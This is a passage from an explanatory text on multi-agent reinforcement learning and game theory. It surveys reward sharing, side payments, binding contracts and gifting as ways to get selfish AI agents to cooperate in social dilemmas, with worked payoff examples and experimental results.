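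The mushroom environment had looked like a social dilemma because of how agents learn, but it is not one. Eating green mushrooms makes more of them grow, and every agent then benefits when others eat them. Even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green mushrooms than red ones. But the benefit arrives many steps later, and agents that started training in a full group did not discover it. They ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little. Agents that trained in gradually larger groups did discover it, without any reward sharing. A designer who saw only the poor result might have blamed conflicting interests and changed the agents' rewards, when the agents needed to start training in smaller groups.

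### Why a team reward can work less well

Willis and colleagues also trained new groups without lowering *s* in stages, using agents that had learned the game alone. These agents learned to cooperate with a team reward but not without sharing. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, groups that shared only as much as the estimated threshold required earned more than groups with a team reward. Agents that kept slightly more of their own reward than the threshold allows also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. The threshold is thus the amount of sharing that reliably gets agents with selfish habits to cooperate, and agents without such habits may need less.

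The team reward gives every agent a reason to raise the total, which is what the researchers measured, so incentives alone do not explain why it did worse. The researchers suggest that the problem is credit assignment, an agent's ability to work out which of its own actions led to a reward. In a group of seven, an apple that an agent collects counts no more for it than an apple that any of the other six collects, so most changes in its reward have nothing to do with what it just did. An agent may even do nothing, see its reward rise because the others are working, and learn to stay idle. Researchers call such agents "lazy". An agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily tell when its own actions helped. This explanation is plausible, but Willis and colleagues did not test it separately.

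OpenAI had already combined individual and team rewards in OpenAI Five, a system of five agents that played the video game Dota 2 as a team. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the developers raised a setting called "team spirit" by hand from 0.3 to 1 during training. At 0.3, each agent kept 76% of its reward and gave 6% to each teammate. At 1, all five received equal shares. This schedule lets agents learn first mainly from their own results and later from the team's, which fits the credit-assignment explanation.

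### Choosing whom to share with

Equal sharing can be wasteful when an agent's actions affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues (2023) showed this with two versions of a three-player prisoner's dilemma. In both, a player gains 1 point by defecting, and cooperating creates 3 points for others. The other two players split those points in one version, while in the other all 3 go to the next player in a ring.

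With equal sharing, each player can keep three fifths of its reward in either version. In the ring, each player can instead keep three quarters and give the remaining quarter to the one player whose cooperation benefits it. A player that defects then breaks even, because it gains three quarters of a point and loses the same amount, a quarter of 3 points.

The advantage of sharing with a single neighbour grows with the number of players. In a ring of ten, each player could keep three quarters of its reward this way, but only a quarter if it shared equally with everyone. When every player affects all the others equally, sharing selectively has no such advantage. Each player must then share more as the group grows, because the benefit of its cooperation is spread across more players and each has less to give back.

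The researchers also wrote a program that finds the best pattern of sharing for any social dilemma with a payoff table. It took 86 seconds for one game with 17 players, and each additional player roughly tripled the time. Because the time grows this quickly, a designer working with a large group would have to know in advance who affects whom.

A reward-sharing pattern that makes everyone cooperate can still divide the gains in a way that some find unfair. Suppose one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are three times as large as the other's, and mutual cooperation gives them 9 and 3. In Willis and colleagues' solution, the richer player has to give up half of its reward, since it would defect if it kept more. Both players end up with 6. Each does better than under mutual defection, which gives them 3 and 1, but the richer player could reasonably object that most of the gain goes to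 the other.

### Weights that agents learn, and mixed populations

The developers of OpenAI Five set the sharing weights themselves, but Gemp and colleagues let agents learn them during training. In their method, D3C, each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward and changes the split when its results get worse. Sharing doesn't change the total reward, so an agent can receive only what another gives up.

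In a five-player version of the river-cleaning game, when agents were trained directly to maximise their total reward, three always collected apples while two cleaned the river and earned nothing from apples. With D3C, agents took turns and all earned a positive reward. Both the total and the individual rewards were higher than without sharing. But D3C does not guarantee the highest possible total, and in experiments with learning agents it generally fell short of groups trained to maximise that total.

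McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether all agents should have the same preferences. They gave each agent a social value orientation, a term from psychology for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others, and expressed it as an angle. An agent at 0° cares only about its own reward, an agent at 45° wants its reward to equal the average of the others', and an agent at 90° wants the others to receive everything. Each agent lost points in proportion to how far the actual division was from the one it preferred.

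In the river-cleaning game, populations made up entirely of agents at 90° earned an average total of 564, while mixed populations with an average of 75° earned 1,939. In an apple-harvesting game, the all-90° populations earned more than the mixed ones, 1,553 compared with 1,168, but their rewards were very unequal, which the total doesn't reflect. On a scale from 0, where one agent receives everything, to 1, where all receive the same, they scored 0.29, while the mixed populations scored 0.76. Every agent in the all-90° populations wanted the others to have the reward, but some agents still had to receive it, and a few came to specialise in receiving it while most did the work.

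### Real transfers and weights in an objective

In a simulation, it makes little difference whether an agent hands over part of its reward or its developer adds the other agent's reward to its objective, because the agent learns from the same numbers either way. But when the agents have separate principals, the two arrangements have very different consequences.

Suppose the developers of A and B each give their agent an objective that puts a weight of 0.6 on its own principal's payoff and 0.4 on the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma both agents then cooperate, and each principal gets 2. But no money has changed hands, and A's principal can get 3 by having the weight on B's payoff removed, so that its agent defects. Now suppose the two principals are bound by contract to pay each other 40% of what they earn. If A's agent defects, A's principal keeps only 1.8, less than the 2 it would get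 from cooperation, so it no longer has a reason to want a more selfish agent.

Transfers also compensate agents' principals for work that earns nothing directly. After Willis and colleagues introduced sharing in Clean Up, one agent in a recorded run cleaned full-time and collected no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned. If the sharing had changed only the agents' objectives, without transferring any reward, the cleaner's principal would have received nothing and would soon have wanted a different agent.

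Social value orientation and team spirit are removable weights of this kind. Their removability is not a problem when one developer controls all the agents, as OpenAI did, because nobody else can change the weights and the developer cares about the combined result. Willis and colleagues (2023) argue that adopting such weights may not be rational for agents with separate owners, and they propose binding transfers instead. In one of their examples, fishing nations exchange a fixed proportion of their profits, which would give each nation less to gain from overfishing and a stake in the others' catch.

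Such an agreement needs a currency that all parties value equally and a way to enforce payment, which could be a legal contract or a program that pays out automatically. The parties must also want to sign. In the prisoner's dilemma they have good reason to, because without an agreement both will defect. They have less reason in the game of Chicken, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, a lone defector gets 4, and mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. A player who expects the other to defect therefore does better to cooperate. A principal who is confident that the other side will cooperate expects 4 without an agreement and only 3 with one, so will refuse to share.

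## When side payments help and when they backfire

Reward sharing applies one fraction to everything an agent earns. A side payment can instead target the particular action that causes harm. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that people in a conflict can often settle it themselves with such payments. In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops worth more than the rancher gains by letting them roam.

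Suppose letting cattle roam is worth $50 to a rancher and costs a farmer $80. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher $65 to keep them in, which leaves both of them $15 better off. If the law forbids roaming, the rancher would have to pay the farmer at least $80 for permission worth only $50, so the cattle still stay in. The law affects whether the farmer pays, but not where the cattle go. Economists call this the Coase theorem. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) explains that the theorem assumes clear property rights, costless bargaining and equal information on both sides.

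If the theorem held for AI agents, developers could leave the agents' rewards unchanged and let the agents pay each other to cooperate. Whether this works depends on what each agent can promise and which agents can refuse.

### Promise first, then play

In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) modelled side payments as a two-stage game. In the first stage, all players simultaneously make binding promises to pay one another. A promise can depend on everything the players later do, has no upper limit, and takes effect without anyone's consent. In the second stage, the players see all the promises and play the original game with the payments added to their payoffs. The usual solution for such games is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point that play could reach. A player choosing a promise therefore has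 to consider how everyone will respond to it.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, first apply this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B each promise to pay the other 1 point if the other cooperates. The payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 then become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

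If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. A player that defects alone gets 3 but has to pay 1, which leaves it with the 2 it would have had from cooperating. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because neither player's choice affects its own payoff any more.

With larger promises, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. If each player promises 1.5, for example, a lone defector and a lone cooperator both end up with 1.5. A and B would have the same payoffs if they shared their rewards equally. Promises of 1 correspond to each player keeping two thirds of its reward, which is the most it can keep for sharing to work in this game.

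But each player would like the other to make the larger promise. If B promises 1.5 and A only 1.1, B still does better by cooperating, and A ends up with 2.4 and B with 1.6. This competition pushes both promises down towards 1, where the players no longer have a positive reason to cooperate.

### Promises that hurt the other player

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Geffner and colleagues use a version with these payoffs:

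| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither player chooses at random, and in each, one player swerves while the other goes straight. The total payoff is 3 if player 1 swerves and 2 if player 2 does, but player 1 would rather be the one to go straight.

Player 1 can get its way by promising player 2 a payment of 20 points if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. The promise lowers player 1's payoff in that outcome from 1 to −19, which is worse for player 1 than a crash. Player 1 will now go straight whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can see this and swerves, so player 1 gets 2 and never has to pay. Any promise above 11 points would have the same effect.

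Player 2 can use the same trick by promising 20 points to player 1 if player 2 swerves and player 1 goes straight. If both make their promises at the same time, going straight becomes each player's best choice, and they crash.

When players can pay each other, an outcome is efficient only if it has the highest total payoff, because otherwise they could move to an outcome with a higher total and divide the gain. Jackson and Wilkie showed that side payments do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing. A game with an efficient equilibrium can have inefficient ones once players can promise each other payments. Geffner and colleagues trace the problem to a prisoner's dilemma in the promise stage, where each player can gain by using its promises to change the game in its own favour, but all may lose if everyone does so. The problem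 does not arise in the Coase theorem, which assumes that the parties bargain until they agree, whereas each player in Jackson and Wilkie's model makes promises independently.

The trick in Chicken requires a promise that depends on the promiser's own action. Goranko and Turrini (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations*, study promises that depend only on the recipient's action, like those in the prisoner's dilemma above. The promiser pays the same amount whichever action it takes, so the promise cannot change which of its own actions it prefers. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could allow only these promises, which would prevent player 1 from using a promise to commit itself to an action.

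### When the promiser keeps the gain

An efficient result can still leave one player worse off. In Geffner and colleagues' third example, two players each choose between two options, which we can think of as keeping an old system or switching to a new one.

| | Player 2 stays | Player 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 switches | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Whatever player 1 does, player 2 does better by staying, so both stay and get nothing. If both switched, their payoffs would total 7, and player 1 could easily pay player 2 enough to cover its loss of 3.

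But player 1 doesn't need to pay that much. If player 1 is going to switch, player 2 gets −2 by staying, so a promise of slightly more than 1 is enough to make player 2 switch too. With a promise of 1.5, player 1 ends up with 8.5 and player 2 with −1.5, which is less than the 0 it had before.

Player 2 might resist by staying, since player 1 does not want to switch alone. Player 1 can counter this by also promising to pay player 2 three points if both stay. Player 1 would then get −3 if both stay, compared with −2 for switching alone, so switching is its best choice whatever player 2 does. Unless player 2 has made promises that change this, its best response is to switch too. This maximizes the total payoff, but player 2 would have been better off if neither player could make promises.

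### The right to refuse

In Chicken and in the switching game, one player loses because of a promise it never accepted and could not stop. Geffner and colleagues first consider a remedy they call a rollback. After the players make their promises, each votes to keep or cancel all of them, and a single vote to cancel restores the original game.

In the switching game, player 1 could then promise 6 points if both switch, which would give the players 4 and 3. Both plan to accept this promise, but to cancel any other and stay. Player 1 gains nothing by offering less, because player 2 would cancel the offer and both would get 0. In any finite game, the same method can support every division of the highest total payoff that leaves all players better off than in some equilibrium of the original game.

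Geffner and colleagues consider the rollback unrealistic in most settings because it lets players void one another's binding contracts. The rollback seems easier to arrange when AI agents make their promises through a platform, since its operator could hold every promise until the vote is over.

The economists Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva studied contracts that players sign, which are closer to ordinary business practice. Refusing to sign protects a player only from that contract's terms, while a rollback vote protects it from every promise. In the switching game, player 2 could refuse to sign any contract that left it with less than 0. But if player 1 could still promise on its own to pay 3 points when both stay, staying would no longer be a safe alternative for player 2, and it might have to sign a worse deal.

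Consent also helps when neither player wants to make the first promise. Goranko and Turrini give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 4 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The first player to make an offer would have to promise more than 3 to make the other cooperate whatever the first player does. If the other promised nothing in return, the first player would then get less than 2 at best, so it does better to stay silent.

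A conditional offer solves this problem. One player offers to pay the other 3 for cooperating, provided that the other promises the same. If the other accepts, each player still gets 4 from mutual cooperation, but a lone defector now gets only 2. If the other refuses, neither owes anything. In *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), Goranko and Turrini also let players withdraw offers or opt out, which returns them to the last version of the game that both had accepted.

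According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players who take turns making promises can sustain a certain type of efficient outcome in more cases than two who promise simultaneously.

### Many small promises

Geffner and colleagues' own solution does not let anyone cancel a promise. Instead, the players make small promises over many rounds, and any of them can stop the process. Each round has three steps:

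1. Each player promises payments for any outcomes it likes, up to a fixed cap for each outcome. It can promise to pay other players or to destroy some of its own payoff, which economists call burning money.
2. The promises become public and binding, and they change the payoffs.
3. The players vote on whether to hold another round. If anyone objects, they play the game as it now stands.

In the switching game, suppose the cap is 1 point. In each of six rounds, Player 1 promises Player 2 another point for mutual switching. Their payoffs from mutual switching change from 10 and −3 to 9 and −2, then 8 and −1, and so on until they reach 4 and 3. The players then end the promises and switch. If either player departs from this plan before then, they stop making promises at once and both stay.

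This threat works because staying together remains an equilibrium after every round. A player that switches alone loses 2 points, and one round of promises can change any of a player's own payments by at most 1. Player 1 therefore can no longer promise 3 points for staying together in one step, as it did before. If it tries to build up to 3 points over several rounds, player 2 votes against continuing after the first point, and both stay. Geffner and colleagues call this fallback equilibrium a punishment equilibrium.

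Player 1 cannot profit by stopping early either. After two rounds, for example, it would get 8 if both players switched, but player 2 would respond to an early stop by staying. Player 1's best reply would then be to stay too and get 0, so it prefers to continue and end up with 4.

The main theorem covers every game with finitely many players and strategies. If a division of the highest total payoff gives every player strictly more than they get in some Nash equilibrium of the original game, then for some cap, the process of small promises has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly that division.

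The theorem requires the original equilibrium to be non-degenerate. This implies that small changes to the payoffs leave a similar equilibrium in place, so the players always have a punishment to fall back on. The vast majority of equilibria meet the condition, but Geffner and colleagues give an example of one that does not:

| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y | Player 2 chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
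| Player 1 chooses X | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Y | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| Player 1 chooses Z | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both players choosing X is an equilibrium, although both choosing Z would give the highest total payoff. But when both choose X, either player could switch to Y without losing anything, so even a tiny promise can break the equilibrium. Suppose player 1 promises to burn a tiny amount if both choose X, and to pay player 2 the same amount if player 1 chooses X and player 2 chooses Y. Player 1 now does better with Y than with X. Player 2 could offset this by paying player 1 when both choose X, but then player 2 would do better with Y.

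Either way, the only equilibrium left is for both to choose Y, which gives player 1 at least 9 and player 2 about 2. Player 1 can then end the promises. No cap is small enough to prevent this. But if both players got 5.5 from choosing X, neither would be indifferent, and they could reach the best outcome with a cap below 0.25.

Geffner and colleagues also consider players who can burn money but cannot pay each other. They can still reach any outcome that every player strictly prefers to the original equilibrium, by making the tempting alternatives worse. They cannot reach mutual switching in the switching game this way, because player 2 would need compensation.

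### From a possible outcome to an actual one

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it. In the switching game, refusing to continue after the first round and staying is also an equilibrium. Even if both players want to switch, they have to agree on how to divide the 7 points. Player 1 would like to promise 4 and keep 6, while player 2 would like to receive 9 and leave player 1 with 1. If each holds out for its favourite division, they may end up with nothing.

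Geffner and colleagues suggest setting a default, such as an equal split of the gain, for players who have no explicit agreement. Whoever writes the default influences who benefits. They also point out that any player can end the process after the first round, so new bad equilibria cannot be much worse than the old ones. They cite evidence that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives align, but concede that this does not guarantee success.

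Another difficulty is that the number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks. Geffner and colleagues prove that a small enough cap exists but give no formula for it, so a designer could set it too high and destroy the punishment equilibrium, or set it too low and make the negotiation very long.

Agents that learn from experience may not look ahead as a subgame-perfect equilibrium requires. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) simulates agents that play a game repeatedly and gradually shift towards the actions that have given them the highest payoffs. When binding offers were added, the agents learned to avoid strategies that were always worse than some other strategy, but whether they reached the predicted equilibrium depended on the game.

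Side payments also fail when they conflict with a goal that the agent puts ahead of costs. *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2018) considers artificial agents that care about costs only when their assigned goal is not at stake. In one example, agents *a* and *b* each control a light switch. Agent *a* wants *b*'s switch on and has no goal for its own, which costs 5 to turn on and 4 to turn off. Agent *b* wants both switches on. If *b* offers to pay 3 of the cost of turning on *a*'s switch, *a* turns it on and both achieve their goals. If *a*'s goal had been to keep its own switch off, no payment would have changed its choice. A principal who gives an agent an absolute instruction therefore limits what other agents can achieve by paying it.

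### Outsiders who change the game

Someone outside the game can also promise payments. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied this under the name k-implementation, where *k* is the amount the outsider may end up paying. The promises turn an existing Nash equilibrium into one in which each player's strategy is best whatever the others do. Geffner and colleagues note that the outsider promises payments only for outcomes that the players will then avoid, so the outsider pays nothing.

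A side payment can help in Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality game without the bonus, where each agent's payoff is the lower of the two qualities and both can get stuck at 0. If an outsider promises 1 point to any agent that chooses 7 while the other chooses less, then 7 is strictly better than any other choice, whatever the other agent does. Both therefore choose 7, and the outsider pays nothing.

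The method is free only because it was already an equilibrium for both players to choose 7. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator, so an outsider would have to pay each player at least 1 point when both cooperate. That minimum total of 2 points equals the players' combined gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The outsider must also have the money to keep its promises, even if it never expects to pay.

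Outsiders can use the same power to extract money. Ramírez and colleagues illustrate this with a game between two players called Row and Column:

| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses top | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| Row chooses bottom | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Row always does better by choosing bottom, so Column chooses right and both get 10. In the simplest case, Column itself demands 3 points from Row. If Row refuses, Column will pay Row 2 points whenever Row chooses top.

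The threat to pay Row works because Row does worse by refusing than by giving in. If Row refuses, the payment makes top 1 point better for Row than bottom, so Column prefers left and Row ends up with 6, including the payment. If Row gives in, it keeps 7. An outsider can make the same demand and collect the 3 points without contributing anything.

Such threats work only if they are binding, because the outsider loses 2 points by carrying one out. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that pay out automatically, could make binding threats more common. The outsider still risks losing those points if Row fails to foresee Column's response and refuses to pay. A right to refuse would help here too, because if Row could turn down the 2 points in advance, the original game would remain and Row would have no reason to pay.

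### Experiments with people

James Andreoni and Hal Varian published the first laboratory test of side payments in a prisoner's dilemma in 1999. Mutual cooperation paid the two players 6 and 7, and mutual defection paid them 3 and 4. If only one defected, that player got 9 or 11, depending on their role, and the other got nothing. Before playing, each player could promise to pay the other for cooperating. According to Charness and colleagues, the cooperation rate rose from 26% without payments to 50.5% with them.

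In Andreoni and Varian's game, theory predicts promises of 4 and 3, which leave both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Raising each promise by 1 makes cooperation strictly better whatever the other player does. Charness and colleagues wanted a harder test, so they chose three games in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under the predicted promises, but so is mutual defection. Each player therefore still has to trust the other to cooperate.

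Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took part in nine sessions of 16 people. Six sessions allowed payments and three did not. Each person played 25 periods with anonymous partners, whom a computer drew at random from a group of four. In the sessions with payments, both players first chose a binding amount to pay if the other cooperated. They then saw both amounts and chose whether to cooperate. Payoffs were in cents, and participants earned about $15 on average for the hour.

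| | Payoffs if both cooperate | Payoffs if both defect | Cooperation without payments | Cooperation with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 40, 52 | 28, 24 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 32, 52 | 20, 24 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 44, 36 | 32, 28 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

Cooperation roughly quadrupled in all three games. It was lowest in Game 3, where mutual cooperation raised the players' combined payoff by only 20 cents, compared with 40 in the other two.

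About 68% of the pairs of promises were large enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Among these, cooperation rates were 18 to 38 percentage points higher when both promises more than compensated the players for not defecting than when either promise only just did. A player who promises only the minimum to save money may therefore lose the other's cooperation.

Equal promises worked especially well. In Game 1, when the promises were in the range that theory predicts, both players cooperated 77% of the time if the amounts were equal, 52% if unequal amounts narrowed the gap between their payoffs, and 40% if unequal amounts widened it. Charness and colleagues suggest that equal promises may show that both players recognise the problem, or may simply make each more confident that the other will cooperate.

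These experiments tested a narrower kind of promise than Jackson and Wilkie's. Players could pay only for the other player's cooperation, so they could not use a promise to commit themselves to an action, as player 1 did in Chicken. The participants were also unusually strong students, selected for high grades or a degree in mathematics or science. The results are good evidence that people can use simple payments to escape a prisoner's dilemma, but they do not show what people would do with unrestricted promises.

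The payments would work just as well to keep two sellers from undercutting each other's prices. Charness and colleagues therefore warn lawmakers to make sure side contracts are illegal where cooperation between the players would harm the public.

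## Contracts between agents trained by reinforcement learning

Promises that take effect without anyone's consent can backfire, as they do in Chicken. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts that any agent can refuse. The agents are selfish, in that each learns by reinforcement learning from its own reward alone, including whatever a contract adds or takes away.

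### A proposal and a veto

The contracts extend a Markov game in three steps:

1. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract. This is a rule that specifies how much reward each agent will pay or receive in each situation, depending on what the agents do.
2. Every other agent accepts or rejects the proposal. A single rejection cancels it, and the agents play the original game.
3. If everyone accepts, the agents play the same game, but the environment now moves reward between them as the contract specifies. One agent's gain from a transfer is always another's loss, so the contract creates no new reward.

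Suppose A and B face the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the contract makes a lone defector pay a fine to the cooperator. With a fine of 1.5, the payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If the fine is *f* and B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *f* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *f* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when *f* is greater than 1. Both agents have reason to accept the contract, since without it they would defect and get 1 each. Christoffersen and colleagues use the same fine of 1.5 in a version of the game where every payoff is 3 points lower, which does not affect the agents' choices.

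A fine of exactly 1.5 also gives both agents the same payoff in every outcome, which makes this a common-interest game. With a fine of 1.2, both would still cooperate, but the game would be mixed-motive, because a lone defector would get 1.8 and a lone cooperator 1.2. Two separate promises of 1.5 produce the same payoffs as the 1.5 fine, but each agent has a reason to promise slightly less than the other. A contract sets both agents' obligations at once, so neither can reduce its own without the other's agreement.

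### Why the proposer wants the best total

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that contracts can make every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a Markov game socially optimal, meaning that the agents earn the highest possible total reward. Geffner and colleagues' theorem about small promises is weaker in this respect, because it shows only that a good equilibrium exists alongside possible bad ones. The stronger result needs stronger assumptions:

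- The game is fully observable, so a contract can depend on the true situation and on what every agent did.
- The available contracts are rich enough. In particular, they must be able to make departing from the best plan unprofitable and to compensate agents who would otherwise lose from it.
- One agent makes the proposal, and the others can only accept or reject it.
- No agent can break a contract after accepting it.

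The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. Suppose A makes the proposal in the prisoner's dilemma. B gets 1 if it refuses, so it will accept any contract that gives it slightly more than 1. A keeps the rest of the total, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. The largest total is 4, from mutual cooperation. A could propose that B pay it 0.9 when both cooperate, with fines large enough to stop either from defecting. A would then get 2.9 and B would get 1.1.

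If B made the proposal, these payoffs would be reversed. In the switching game, too, the proposer can keep nearly all of the 7 points. The veto ensures that no agent does worse than it would without a contract, but the gain may still be split unfairly. The platform operator or developer who chooses which agent may propose therefore largely determines who benefits.

Tossing a coin for the right to propose would make the agents' expected shares in the prisoner's dilemma equal. If both agents can propose, the theorem can fail, because each may reject a good contract in the hope of getting its own accepted. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for language model agents, every player can design a contract. An approval vote follows, and one of the most popular designs is chosen at random. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) also studies fairness, in a setting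 where a principal offers the same contract to agents that differ from one another. Each agent can decline, and the principal keeps what the agents contribute minus what it pays them.

Outsiders have no veto, so two sellers could still use such a contract to fine each other for cutting prices.

Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) relaxed the assumptions about observation and contracts in an extended journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They proved that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward even when the agents see only part of the situation. But a richer set also gives learning agents more contracts to try, so they may take longer to find a good one. The designer has to weigh the higher reward against this possible delay when choosing which contracts to allow.

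### Learning what a contract is worth

Equilibrium analysis assumes that agents already know how everyone would behave under every contract, but agents trained by reinforcement learning have to learn this by trial and error. Early in training, an agent doesn't know how to behave under a contract it has accepted, so it may pay repeated fines and learn to reject all contracts before it discovers that a good one would benefit it.

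Christoffersen and colleagues propose a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA. The agents first learn how to act in the game under many contracts, without having to choose among them. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a single agent learns to act well under many weightings of its goals.

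The researchers tested contracts in one-move games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and in longer games that simulate traffic, pollution and the use of a shared resource. The pollution game is a version of Clean Up, in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. In the longer games, the researchers set the form of the contract and the agents chose only a number, such as the payment for each piece of waste removed.

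The researchers compared the total reward of contracting agents with that of selfish agents without contracts, agents that could give each other gifts, and a central controller trained to maximise the total. The central controller is mainly a benchmark, since agents with separate owners would not normally hand over control. Contracts raised the total above what selfish agents achieved without them, and MOCA helped the agents find contracts worth accepting. These results show that selfish learners can use a well-designed contract. They provide less evidence about whether agents could design one, because the researchers had already identified which behaviour the contract should reward or penalise.

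### Paying for cleaning or promising to clean

A contract could also commit agents to particular actions without transferring any reward. This works well in the prisoner's dilemma, because both agents gain from a binding agreement to cooperate. Christoffersen and colleagues argue that it fails in Clean Up, where the best plan is for the agents to do different jobs.

Suppose two selfish agents, A and B, collect 3 apples each from a dirty river, but B could collect 12 if A cleaned full-time. A would reject a contract that only commits it to cleaning, because it would be left with nothing. If the contract committed both to cleaning, nobody would collect the apples. But a contract could instead make B give A 0.05 points for each piece of waste that A removes. If each apple is worth 1 point and A removes 100 pieces, A gets 5 points and B keeps 7, so both do better than before.

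The agents could instead take turns at cleaning, but an agreement that covers only the next action cannot guarantee the cleaner its turn at the apples. A longer agreement would have to cover many possible situations. Willis and colleagues point out that agents would have to decide which contracts to accept for every combination of actions in every situation, and that writing each contract might also have a cost. A fixed payment per piece of waste removed avoids most of this work and lets the cleaner decide when and where to clean.

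### Gifts that agents stopped giving

Two years before the work on contracts, Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents give each other points during play without any prior agreement. Ten agents played an apple-harvesting game much like Commons Harvest, each with a "gifting beam". Each gift was worth 1 point, split equally among the other agents within the beam's range. Agents could also tag one another with a laser, which removed the target from the game for 25 steps.

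Lupu and Precup compared three rules for gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost the point it gave away. Under the other two, the giver lost no points but could give only from a budget. One budget was fixed at 40 points per episode, and the other started at zero and grew by 1 point for every two apples the agent collected.

Agents without gifts began to overharvest after about 1,000 episodes of training, and their rewards were low from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. The same happened to both groups with gift budgets. Only the agents with zero-sum gifts avoided it. They reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

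Generosity was only a small part of the reason. Early in training, the agents chose many of their actions at random, so they sometimes gave gifts by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver then lost a point whenever another agent was within range. Lupu and Precup believe the agents learned to tag others to get them out of range. When overharvesting began, these agents already aimed well and could quickly reduce the number of agents competing for apples. The other groups also eventually protected the apples by tagging, but they had to learn how first.

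To separate the two effects, the researchers tested the trained agents with both beams switched off. Agents with zero-sum gifts became greedy more slowly, which suggests that the gifts had encouraged some restraint, but they eventually became greedy like all the others. By then, zero-sum gifts had almost disappeared, because each agent did better by accepting gifts and giving none. The gifts changed how the agents learned but created no lasting common interest. The agents also could not tell one another apart, so they had no way to reward a generous agent or withhold gifts from a selfish one.

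Gifts are more promising when cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agents only have to find it. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) found in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that gifts made selfish agents more likely to settle on the better of two equilibria in risky coordination games. Neither agent gains by leaving that equilibrium, so they no longer need the gifts once they reach it.

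Later methods made gifts depend on who receives them or on how well the giver is doing. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent infers its relationship with every other agent and gives each a fraction of its reward accordingly. Agents in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* send one another tokens when they judge that they are doing well enough. This method sustained significantly more cooperation than earlier peer-incentive methods in three social dilemmas. The researchers also tested it with some agents departing from the protocol and with messages failing to arrive, problems that a method for separately owned agents would have to withstand.

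### Learning whom to pay

An agent that treats giving as just another action has trouble learning the value of a gift, because the giver loses reward immediately but the recipient changes its behaviour only after it has learned from the gift, often many episodes later. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this problem called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO).

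Each LIO agent has two parts. One chooses actions in the usual way. The other, called the incentive function, observes what the other agents do and decides how much reward to give each of them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and receive rewards from the environment and from one another.
2. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more of both kinds of reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new behaviour.
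4. Each agent calculates how its payments in the first episode affected its own environmental reward in the second. It changes its incentive function to increase that reward, minus a cost for the payments.

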